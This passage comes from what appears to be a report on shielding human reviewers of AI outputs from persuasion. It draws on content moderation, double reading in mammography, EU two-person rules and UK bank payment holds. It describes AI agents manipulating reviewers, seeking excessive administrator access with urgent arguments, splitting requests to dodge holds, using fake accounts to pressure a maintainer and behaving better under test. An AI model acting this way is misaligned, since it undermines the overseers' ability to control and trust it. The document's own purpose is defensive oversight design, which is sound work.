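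A moderator who can't bear a certain kind of image can pass it to a colleague, and that solves most of the problem. A reviewer of AI outputs should also be free to stop, but the organisation should record her reason. Her unease may be evidence that the output is manipulative, and the organisation loses that evidence if she passes the output on without explanation.

In the image experiments, people imagined what was behind the blur. A reviewer who reads a redacted message may similarly guess at the missing words. If she guesses that the AI gave a good reason, she may approve the request because of an argument the AI never made. A note saying what kind of text was removed, such as "two sentences about the deadline", would leave her less to guess.

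Wellbeing checks would miss most manipulation because, as the trials of AI advice suggest, people seldom notice it. A reviewer who has come to like an AI and trust its work might even score better on these checks than before. Monitoring for distress and monitoring for manipulation also need different privacy rules. Nearly a third of the moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied at least somewhat doubted that its wellbeing service was confidential, and those with doubts were more distressed. To detect compromised reviewers, however, an organisation has to examine their verdicts. It should keep the two systems separate so that reviewers don't come under suspicion for telling a counsellor about a bad week.

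### Moderators who begin to believe what they review

Moderators can also be influenced without being distressed. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports of moderators who began to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust after reviewing conspiracy theories. The study then tested whether professional moderators are susceptible to the effect.

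In the first experiment, 199 moderators at TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After another task, they rated the accuracy of the same headlines mixed with 32 new ones. They judged 45.3% of the new headlines to be true and 48.5% of the repeated ones. The difference is only 3.2 percentage points, but it came from a single earlier reading and was about as large for false headlines as for true ones.

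In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting they were, when they first saw them. This prevented repetition from making false headlines more believable. The same approach also worked in surveys of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

General warnings seem much less useful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that cues about whether particular statements were true or false changed the effect, but telling people some statements might be false didn't reliably reduce it. A banner saying "AI can make mistakes" above every output is therefore unlikely to help much.

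The accuracy remedy is easy enough to use in AI review. A reviewer who checks only whether an output is polite, complete or within policy is much like the moderators who rated how interesting the headlines were. She will read its claims without judging their accuracy, and may find them more believable when the next output repeats them. Before answering anything else, she could mark whether each important claim listed on her form is accurate, with "don't know yet" as an option. This would be practical for five claims, but not for the dozens that an AI can make in one conversation.

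Part of the benefit may come from people remembering their first rating and sticking to it. That would help when the first rating was right, but could make a wrong one harder to correct. The experiments also used short headlines rather than a system that could argue with the reviewer. Rating claims one by one doesn't protect against an output that misleads with true statements.

### Whether tired or distressed reviewers are easier to persuade

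None of these studies of moderators and red-teamers tested whether tired or distressed reviewers are easier to persuade. Lin and colleagues come closest, but they didn't compare fresh moderators with tired ones, or healthy moderators with those who had symptoms.

Tiredness could make reviewers easier or harder to persuade. Checking a claim takes effort, so tired reviewers may check less, but they may also skim the argument meant to persuade them. The pathologists in an earlier study gave an AI's estimates more weight when they were short of time, though time pressure isn't the same as tiredness. Trauma can also make people more distrustful, as it did the woman in Barcelona, and a distrustful reviewer might reject good outputs as well as bad ones.

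An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning moderators to review the same AI outputs either before or after a normal shift. Some outputs would include an argument for a wrong verdict, and others would request the same verdict without an argument. If tiredness increased wrong approvals equally for both, the problem would be carelessness. If the increase were larger for outputs with arguments, the problem would be that tired moderators are easier to persuade. Rest would help with either problem, but removing the arguments would help only with the second.

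Until somebody runs it, organisations can reasonably schedule the hardest reviews, such as long safety arguments, for the start of a shift. The decline in Anthropic's testers over a session justifies this, whatever its cause.

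## Rules that require two people to agree

If a tired or persuaded reviewer approves something dangerous, a colleague may still refuse it. Some organisations therefore act only when two people agree, and EU law will soon require this for one kind of AI output.

### Two checks on a biometric match

The rule, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist. *Recital 17* defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

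The European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting on a match unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it, so a single refusal stops the action. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of this software, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's effect, depending on each country's law.

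The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed it from 2 August 2026. There is therefore no record yet of how well it works.

Its main weakness is that "separately" could mean very little. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, which explains the purpose of the rule, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and adds that automatic log entries could be enough to record the two checks. Neither text specifies whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. If a stadium's operator decides that an alert is a correct match and asks a colleague to confirm it, the log will show two verifications, even though the colleague knew the operator's verdict before checking.

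The software can also lead both people to make the same mistake. It searches a database for the face most similar to the suspect's, so when it picks an innocent person, that person probably looks a lot like the suspect to anyone who compares the pictures.

### What a second reader adds to a mammogram

Breast screening provides much better evidence about two-person review. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies in which two readers found 83% of cancers and one reader found 75%, a difference of roughly one cancer for every 1,000 women screened. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the studies used film instead of digital images. The guideline panel voted ten to nine to call the benefit "small"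 rather than "moderate".

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands in which neither reader could see the other's verdict. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, finding 82 more cancers and raising 530 false alarms.

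This Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, much as either person can block a match under Article 14(5). English centres instead settle disagreements by arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed a trial with 46 centres, of which 13 sent disputed cases to a third reader and 33 had a group of two or more readers reach a consensus. Arbitration reduces false alarms, but one reader's correct suspicion may not be enough for a recall.

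### How often both reviewers are persuaded

Suppose a misleading output persuades each of two reviewers with probability p. Let X be 1 if it persuades the first reviewer and 0 if it doesn't, and define Y in the same way for the second. Each variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). If their correlation is r, their covariance is r·p(1 − p), and the probability that the output persuades both is

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

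For p = 0.2, this gives:

| Correlation r | Chance that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

One reviewer alone would approve 20% of misleading outputs. Requiring a second reviewer to agree lowers that rate by 16 percentage points if the two reviewers' errors are independent, but by only 8 points if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5. In general, if each reviewer alone would approve a share p of misleading outputs, the second reviewer reduces wrong approvals by (1 − r)·p(1 − p), so r is the fraction of an independent reviewer's benefit that is lost.

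The figures from Coolen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r for radiologists. The second readers caught 82 cancers that the first readers had missed, and another 162 were found before the next screening, after both readers had passed the images. The first readers therefore missed 244 of about 860 cancers, or 28%. If the second readers had missed the same share independently, both would have missed about 8%. Both missed 19%, which implies that r was about 0.5.

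This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 162 cancers would not have been visible at the time of screening. It also assumes that both readers were equally good. But it shows that hiding verdicts doesn't make people independent, since some cancers are hard for everyone to see.

### Why reading the same text raises the correlation

Some misleading texts are more persuasive than others, and this makes reviewers' errors coincide. Suppose one text in five is strong and persuades 80% of reviewers, while the others persuade 5%. On average, a reviewer still falls for 20% of them. But both members of a pair fall for

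0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13%,

instead of 4%, so r is (0.13 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.56. A third reviewer of the same text would reduce the figure only to about 10%. With three fully independent reviewers it would be 0.8%.

An AI that can choose among drafts makes this worse. If it always sends a strong text, each reviewer falls for it 80% of the time, and both do 64% of the time even though their errors on that text are uncorrelated. A second reviewer is therefore no substitute for limiting how persuasive the material is.

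An experiment with radiologists shows how people given the same advice make the same errors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accepting an automated system's advice despite contrary evidence is called automation bias.

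| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose two inexperienced readers see the same suggestions, 30% of which are wrong, and their errors have no other common cause. At the rates in the table, each would be wrong on about 38% of cases. Both would be wrong on about 22%, compared with 15% if their errors were unrelated. The shared suggestions alone would produce an r of about 0.3 for these readers and about 0.14 for two very experienced readers.

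The AI was simulated, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong so often. Experience may also protect people more on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune. Neither experiment included an AI that argued for its suggestion.

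### When AI replaces part of the second reading

If reviewers tend to make the same errors, a second check that fails in different ways could be more useful than another person. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this kind of check with 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI scored each set of mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read sets scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

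Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
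| Interval cancers (found between screenings), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was meant to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

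For most women, one radiologist with AI support did at least as well as two without it. MASAI's design doesn't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of sending the riskiest cases to two people. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, is closer to a test of independent checks because its radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An AI and one radiologist together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

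These results are good evidence that the second check doesn't have to be human, although Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the method still needs at least one human radiologist. However, no radiologist was judging whether the AI was trustworthy, and the AI had no stake in the verdict. In MASAI, the AI decided which mammograms needed a second reader. An agent whose requests are under review should never decide which of them need a second reviewer, because it could make a dangerous request look routine. A separate model or a fixed rule could decide this instead.

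### Conformity and reduced effort

A second reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict may go along with it. Cooper and colleagues could measure this because English screening software lets readers replace the first verdict with the word "Entered". Their data covered 1,119,191 women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the verdict was visible and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden.

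The second readers did not seem to copy decisions to clear a woman. When the first reader saw no problem, the second recalled about 2.3% of women at their first screening, with or without seeing the first verdict. This is mildly encouraging for AI review, where the danger is that people copy an approval. But the first reader clears about 95% of women, so a colleague learns very little from one more clearance. An approval from someone who has spent a day on a difficult safety assessment would probably influence a colleague more.

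The comparison was not randomised. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader worked blind. First readers had no earlier verdict to copy, so some of the differences between centres must have other causes. Blinding was associated with slightly fewer false alarms per cancer found, but no clear change in the number of cancers detected.

Seniority affects conformity too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms in north-east Scotland, where the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced. The records don't show which second readers looked, and greater agreement was not associated with finding fewer cancers. Still, if a junior and a senior reviewer check the same output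 and the second can see the first's verdict, the junior should go first.

People may also try less hard when they know that someone else will check. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is most likely when nobody can identify each person's contribution. The screening studies did not measure effort, although Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a "safety net". Even a moderate effect could remove almost all the benefit of a second reviewer. If having a colleague raised each reviewer's chance of being persuaded from 20% to 30%, and r were 0.5, both would approve 19.5% of misleading outputs, compared with 20% for one reviewer working alone.

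Recording each reviewer's verdict and reason under their name should help keep reviewers from relying on each other. Including some outputs with known faults should also help, because the organisation can count the faults each reviewer misses.

### Making two reviewers more independent

The easiest improvement is to hide each reviewer's verdict until both have recorded one, which only requires a software change. They can discuss the case afterwards, but their first verdicts should stay on record. Otherwise the more confident or senior reviewer may settle the question, and the log will wrongly show that they agreed.

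Hiding each reviewer's verdict from the other doesn't help if both have read the same persuasive explanation, so they should also see different material. For the payroll code, one reviewer could read the agent's explanation and the other could work without it. Both still need the records that could reveal a serious fault. If only one of them could see that the code removes the check for duplicate payments, the other's approval would add nothing on that point.

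The reviewer who hasn't read the AI's argument should not talk to the AI or hear the argument from her colleague. Most of the analysts in the coin-flip trial repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, so a persuaded reviewer can easily pass them on. If the two reviewers need to communicate before deciding, they could ask each other only about the records, such as where to find the database settings.

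Different backgrounds should help when they lead the two reviewers to check different things. An accountant reviewing the invoice request might ask why an auditor would need 412 rows, while a security engineer might open the file to see what it contains. Two accountants would be more likely to share an assumption about what auditors usually receive. This is plausible, but none of the studies here measured whether mixed pairs are harder to persuade.

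Alignment researchers have proposed combining several of these ideas to handle new AI models that may be unusually persuasive. Only a small, designated staff would interact with a new model. They would always work in pairs whose members differed in background, gender and ethnicity. They could not change code or access permissions, so the model would gain less by persuading them, and it would not remember who they were. In one version, the two could not talk directly, and one would have to approve each of the model's replies before the other saw it.

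Separating what people read from what they can change is the strongest part of the proposal because it limits the damage even if both people are persuaded. The approval step is weaker because the person who approves the replies, like a case manager, may be persuaded by what she reads. She filters the replies for her partner, so the pair doesn't provide two independent verdicts. Two people reading every reply together would be even less independent, although one might notice the other behaving strangely.

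The proposal also assumes that persuasion is gradual and that a persuaded person can't persuade a colleague as effectively as the AI did. The second assumption may be true of charm or flattery that depends on a long conversation, but it is much less likely to be true of a good argument, which anyone can repeat.

Finally, the organisation has to know that its two reviewers are two different people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, so apparent agreement among several people may come from a single AI. A pipeline should count only approvals from people the organisation has assigned and identified, and the AI should have no say in choosing them.

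### What to do when the two disagree

Reviewers who work more independently will disagree more often, which sends more cases to an arbiter. In the Scottish data, moving from high to moderate agreement (from 0.8 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect) would add 36 such cases per 1,000. A manager who treats disagreement as a sign of poor work may therefore push reviewers to conform, which makes a second check useless.

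Letting a third reviewer break ties reduces the number of good requests that are refused, but increases the number of misleading ones that are approved. Suppose reviewers make errors independently and each wrongly refuses 10% of good requests. Requiring two reviewers to agree would block 19% of good requests, and adding a tie-breaker would reduce this to 2.8%. But if the AI has a 20% chance of persuading each reviewer to approve a misleading request (p = 0.2), the tie-breaker would raise the approval of such requests from 4% to 10.4%, because the AI would need to persuade only two reviewers out of three.

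If an action would be hard to reverse, a refusal should stand unless someone can use the records to answer the objection. A third person could receive the objection and the relevant files, but not the AI's explanation or how the others voted. If an accountant refuses because a file may contain raw invoice rows, the third person can open the file and check.

Decisions that both reviewers agree on may also be worth checking. To reduce unnecessary recalls, some English screening centres send cases to arbitration even when both readers want to recall the woman. An organisation reviewing AI outputs could do the same for its most dangerous approvals by asking a third person who has read none of the AI's text to look for a fault that both reviewers missed.

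## Bank payment holds and the case for delaying decisions

A third person can check an approved request for faults only if the action waits until they finish. Since October 2024, British banks have had a legal power to delay some payments in this way. The power targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. The deceived customer is much like a compromised reviewer. She has the authority to approve the payment, may believe it is legitimate, and may insist on it when the bank objects.

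### What the UK rule allows

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require a bank to deliver an electronic payment by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let the bank take longer if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then hold the payment while it makes enquiries with the customer or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank. The hold can last only as long as these enquiries require, and no later than the end of the fourth business day after the order. A payment ordered on a Thursday could be held until the end of the following Wednesday.

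The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful. This notice is also due by the end of the business day after the order. The bank must cover any charges or interest that the delay causes. The power applies only to sterling payments within the UK.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that a suspicion needs a factual basis, and that being unusual doesn't by itself make a payment suspicious. A bank must release a payment once it has established that the payment should go ahead, and it can't routinely wait out the four days. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had learned nothing more. The regulator replied that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment.

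Under this rule, the bank decides when the hold ends, and the fraudster has not been talking to the bank. That feature suits AI review well. The trigger suits it less well, because a hold that starts only when somebody is suspicious would miss most cases in which an AI has persuaded a reviewer without anyone noticing. It would be safer to hold every request of a dangerous kind, such as any request for wider access.

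### Fraud losses since 2024

The two main measures of this fraud seem to contradict each other. UK Finance, a trade body, reported that losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023.

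Much of the difference arises because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier uses the payment date. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concern payments made before the new rules. But Frontier's estimate covers only losses reported within six months, so it leaves out many of the scams that victims take longest to report. UK Finance objects that these are the scams that are increasing.

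Even if losses did fall, holds may not be the reason. Frontier evaluated a different rule, which made banks reimburse most victims and took effect about three weeks before the power to delay payments. That rule gave banks a strong reason to improve all their defences at once. One firm introduced holds for riskier payments together with new detection software, clearer warnings and customer education. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast, but this doesn't show how much the holds contributed.

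Better evidence would show how many held payments were fraudulent, how many were genuine, and how often customers went ahead anyway. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through, but banks keep these records internally and the regulator can ask to see them.

### Customers who insist on paying

Warnings alone probably stop too few people. The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay, Opinium shows banks' scam warnings fail to stop* describes a survey of 2,000 UK adults in which about two-thirds said they ignored their bank's warnings. Tunic Pay sells fraud prevention, so it had an interest in this result. Also, most of the warnings people ignore are about genuine payments.

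Romance scams suggest that a few days' wait may not be enough. UK Finance reports that victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, sometimes over months or years. They have plenty of time to reconsider between payments, but they usually remain in contact with the fraudster. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), losses to romance, investment and purchase scams reached record highs in 2025, while losses to impersonation scams fell to a record low. Impersonators often rely on panic, for example by posing as the victim's bank and claiming that her money is in danger. This is what we would expect if banks' defences worked better against urgency than against trust, though criminals may simply have moved to more profitable scams.

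Banks told Frontier that in risky cases their specialist teams often have to talk to the customer directly to "break the spell", as they call it. Some firms warned the Financial Conduct Authority that a customer who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank if the first one refuses. Under the final guidance, a bank may use the delay to try to persuade the customer not to pay.

An outsider can sometimes settle the matter faster than a delay would. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to spot signs of fraud and call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme's 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 with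 preventing £58.8 million of losses.

### The cost to genuine payments

Every hold on a genuine payment inconveniences someone who did nothing wrong. A house purchase could fall through, or a supplier could refuse to ship goods. The bank covers charges and interest but not wider losses, such as a missed investment, so honest customers bear part of the cost of catching fraud.

So far, these drawbacks don't seem to have put people off. Frontier found that banks' stronger controls had added friction, mostly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, but saw no clear sign that people were making fewer bank transfers. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of UK adults said they would accept "slight delays" in return for security. However, it is much easier to agree to slight delays than to a four-day hold on the day of a house purchase.

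### How much persuasion wears off

A hold might protect a reviewer because a false sense of urgency can fade, someone can check the facts, the reviewer can consult other people, and the persuasion itself may weaken. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* makes the argument about urgency when it suggests slowing payments to allow deliberation. The evidence that persuasion weakens by itself is discouraging, although this effect would be attractive because it would require no work from anyone.

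In the *Science* study of December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again about a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained. More than half of the influence had therefore disappeared without any correction, but few organisations could delay every important decision by a month.

A four-day hold would probably remove much less. If the effect faded at a constant daily rate, and 36% to 42% remained after 30 days, then the share remaining after four days would be between

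0.36^(4/30) = 87% and 0.42^(4/30) = 89%.

People may forget faster at first, which would leave less of the effect on day four. But unless it recovers later, at least the 36% to 42% seen after a month should remain.

Suppose a reviewer approves a request when she is at least 50% confident that it is safe, and the AI's argument raises her confidence from 40% to 55%. If 88% of that shift remains after four days, she is at about 53% and still approves, so a four-day hold only delays her mistake. If 40% remains after a month, she is at 46% and refuses.

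Political opinions may fade differently from verdicts on a piece of work. A reviewer who has recorded her approval might defend it more stubbornly than someone who answered a survey. She could also reread the AI's explanation on the last day and be persuaded again. The effect of good arguments presumably fades too, so a reviewer who waits without keeping notes may forget a sound reason for approving. The other three benefits depend on what people do during the hold, so the design effort should go there.

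### An agent asks for wider access

Suppose an agent helps a company's support staff by looking up customer orders. It can read the order database but can't change anything. On Monday afternoon it requests administrator access to all 40 of the company's servers. It says that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the company's software and that it needs to install the fix tonight. The reviewer finds this convincing and approves the request.

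The company's rules impose a two-day hold on any new administrator access. During the hold, the agent keeps its old permissions and can still look up orders, but it can't message anyone about the request, and the reviewer can't reopen its explanation. These restrictions on contact matter because if a fraudster keeps calling a romance-scam victim during a four-day wait, the victim is exposed to four more days of persuasion. Alignment researchers have proposed much shorter breaks for people who talk to new models, with fewer than one message every four minutes and an hour's rest after each hour. These breaks would slow the conversation but wouldn't provide new evidence.

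A security engineer starts checking as soon as the hold begins. She sees the request and the company's records, but not the agent's argument. The software maker's website confirms that the flaw is real and serious. The company's inventory shows that only one of the 40 servers runs the affected version. She installs the fix on that server herself, which takes 20 minutes.

On Wednesday, a reviewer who has read none of the agent's text receives the request and the engineer's findings. He refuses, because the agent no longer needs the access. If the agent had needed to do the work itself, he could have given it access to one server for two hours. Nobody has to decide whether the agent was manipulating the first reviewer or had honestly asked for too much.

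The first reviewer would probably have waived the hold on Monday if she could have, because the argument that won her approval was also an argument for acting quickly. The company should therefore let only someone the agent has not persuaded end a hold early, and only on evidence that person has checked. Banks similarly release a payment after their enquiries clear it. A request that nobody confirms by the end of the hold should lapse, because otherwise an overworked second reviewer could approve it by doing nothing.

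The agent might also try to get around the hold by asking for 40 small permissions instead of one large one, or by taking the same request to a different reviewer, just as a determined customer can go to another bank. Frontier found that yearly losses to international scams, which fall outside both UK rules, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. It couldn't establish how much of the rise came from fraudsters shifting to payments the rules don't cover, although most of the people it interviewed thought fraudsters were changing their tactics. A hold on access should therefore be based on the total access an agent has requested across all its reviewers.

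### When waiting does harm

Some emergencies are real. If attackers were already using the flaw on Monday, leaving the server exposed for two days could have been worse than anything the agent was likely to do. If a rule stops people from preventing a disaster, staff will find ways around it or managers will abolish it after the first bad outcome.

The hold in the example avoids most of this problem because it delays the agent's access without delaying the repair. An engineer on call could install the fix on Monday night or disconnect the server until morning. This works only if a person can do the urgent part without the agent. When a network is under automated attack, for example, the AI might be the only defender fast or skilled enough. For such cases, the company could decide in advance what the agent may do without waiting, such as blocking traffic for an hour, and keep everything else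 under the hold. Larger businesses can make a similar arrangement with their bank, agreeing in advance that the delay power won't apply to their payments. Such an exemption may be unwise, but because it is agreed beforehand, a fraudster can't talk an employee into it during a phone call.

Time pressure can also return at the end of a hold. If the second reviewer first opens the file an hour before the deadline, the decision will be rushed despite the two-day wait. The checks should begin when the hold does, with a named person responsible for them.

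### Holding an action or undoing it

An organisation that can reverse a mistake has less need to wait. Let p be the chance that an approved request is harmful, h the chance that the hold would catch it, L the cost of the harm, and r the share of that harm that the organisation could later undo. A hold is worth its cost c if

p × h × (1 − r) × L > c.

Suppose 1% of approved requests are harmful, each harmful request would cost £200,000, and the hold catches half of them. If the organisation can't undo any of the harm, the hold saves an average of £1,000 per request, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs £300 per request. If the organisation can undo 90% of the harm, the hold saves only £100 per request and is no longer worthwhile.

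Bank transfers are closer to the first case. Frontier found that banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for reimbursement. Victims get back much more because the banks reimburse them from their own funds. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks returned 88% of the losses covered by the rule in its first 18 months. But the banks then bear the loss, and the criminals usually keep the money. Similarly, insurance can help a company afford an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't make them reversible.

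Alignment researchers have proposed that AI developers prepare a quick rollback for every model they release. One person would be able to restore the previous version in under a minute, and the developer could withdraw a model from use just as quickly. This is a sensible precaution, and it has an advantage over a hold because it costs almost nothing until someone uses it. It also helps with faults that no reviewer could have found before release. But restoring the old model doesn't reverse what the new one has already done, and the same is true of most rollbacks:

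| Approved action | What a rollback restores | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code, with earlier versions saved | The old code | Wrong payments that the new code made |
| Giving an agent wider access | The old permissions | Copies of data the agent took |
| Emailing a file to an outsider | Nothing | The outsider's copy |
| Releasing a new model | The old model | Opinions and decisions the new one influenced |

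A rollback also depends on someone noticing that it is needed. A person persuaded by the model may see no reason to start one, so the decision should go to someone who watches records of the model's actions and doesn't talk to it. r has to include the chance that this person notices in time. If an organisation could undo 90% of the harm but would notice only a third of cases soon enough, r is 0.3, and the hold in the example saves £700 per request instead of £100. An agent with administrator access might also be able to delete the backups, so access to the rollback system should always be subject to a hold.

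Companies can often use a hold to test what an action would do. While the request for server access was on hold, the company could have let the agent install its fix on a copy of one server, with no real customer data and no connection to the rest of the network. The engineer could then have compared the copy before and after to see whether the agent changed anything besides the flawed software. An agent that recognised the copy as a test might behave better there than on the real server, so a clean result would better justify access to one server than to all 40.

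## A worked pipeline and how to test it

Rewriters, second reviewers and holds depend on the reviewer being the person who clicks "approve". Someone with the reviewer's password could approve a request without persuading anybody. So before combining these safeguards, a company needs a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want and how they might get it.

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat human oversight in general as if it were a piece of software. They map how information moves between the AI, its users, the reviewers and their managers, and look for places where someone could interfere. Most of the team works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

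### What the company has to protect

Suppose a company's AI agents must ask permission before they send files, change code or gain access to servers. The main items on the list by Ditz and colleagues would then look like this:

| What to protect | How the company could lose it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' login details | Someone approves a request in a reviewer's name | Monitoring for intruders, encrypted connections |
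| Personal data that reviewers can see | Customer records leak from the review system | Encrypted storage |
| Reviewers' understanding of the agent | Someone secretly alters the model or its logs | Open records of components, training data and dependencies |
| Reviewers' power to intervene | A flood of traffic cuts them off from the agent | Filtering of network traffic |
| Reviewers' control over their own actions | Someone threatens a reviewer | Training, and a secure way to report threats |
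| Reviewers' motives | Someone bribes a reviewer | Rules on conflicts of interest, with compulsory disclosure |

Ditz and colleagues call these defences a minimum. They also recommend that an independent team regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses.

Their model has three ways into the review process: the users' login, the reviewers' login and the managers' access. Companies could easily overlook the managers. Managers give reviewers instructions, so an agent that persuades a manager may not need to persuade a reviewer. In this company, managers can stop an agent but can't approve its requests on a reviewer's behalf.

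Ditz and colleagues say much less about an AI that persuades reviewers through the outputs they are checking. Their examples are mostly outsiders who steal logins, threaten or bribe, and AI agents that use stolen logins or hide their actions. Training reviewers to recognise a fake email helps against some of these attacks, but it would probably help less against a good argument in the output itself.

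### Sorting requests by stakes and reversibility

Reviews can get worse when requests arrive too often or under time pressure, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out, so the company can't give every request its full attention. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest letting software handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. People would review actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar. The company could sort its requests like this:

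| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Short form, which software approves and a reviewer samples (renaming draft files) | Short form and one reviewer (emailing a customer a delivery date) |
| **High stakes** | Two separate reviewers (changing the payroll code a week before payday) | Two separate reviewers and a hold (sending invoice data to an outsider, gaining administrator access) |

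Software fills in the short form from the activity log. The form lists the action, the files and people involved, and the user's original instruction, with no free text from the agent.

For high-stakes requests, both reviewers judge the records and write down a verdict before either learns the other's. Then one reviewer reads the agent's explanation as rewritten by a weaker model, while the other never sees the explanation. If the action is also hard to undo, an engineer checks the facts during a two-day hold, under the same rules as for the server request.

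Fixed rules should sort requests by which tool the agent wants to use and what data it would touch, not by the agent's own description. Reid and colleagues would also send low-confidence actions to a person. An agent's doubt is a good reason to scrutinize a request more closely, but a request shouldn't get less scrutiny because the agent is confident.

Suppose the agents make 1,000 requests a week. Of these, 800 are low-stakes and easy to undo, 150 are low-stakes and hard to undo, 40 need two reviewers, and 10 need two reviewers and a hold. Assume a form takes two minutes, each full review takes 15 minutes, the engineer's check takes an hour, and a reviewer samples 5% of the first group. The work then comes to about 41 hours a week. Giving all 1,000 requests two full reviews would take 500 hours.

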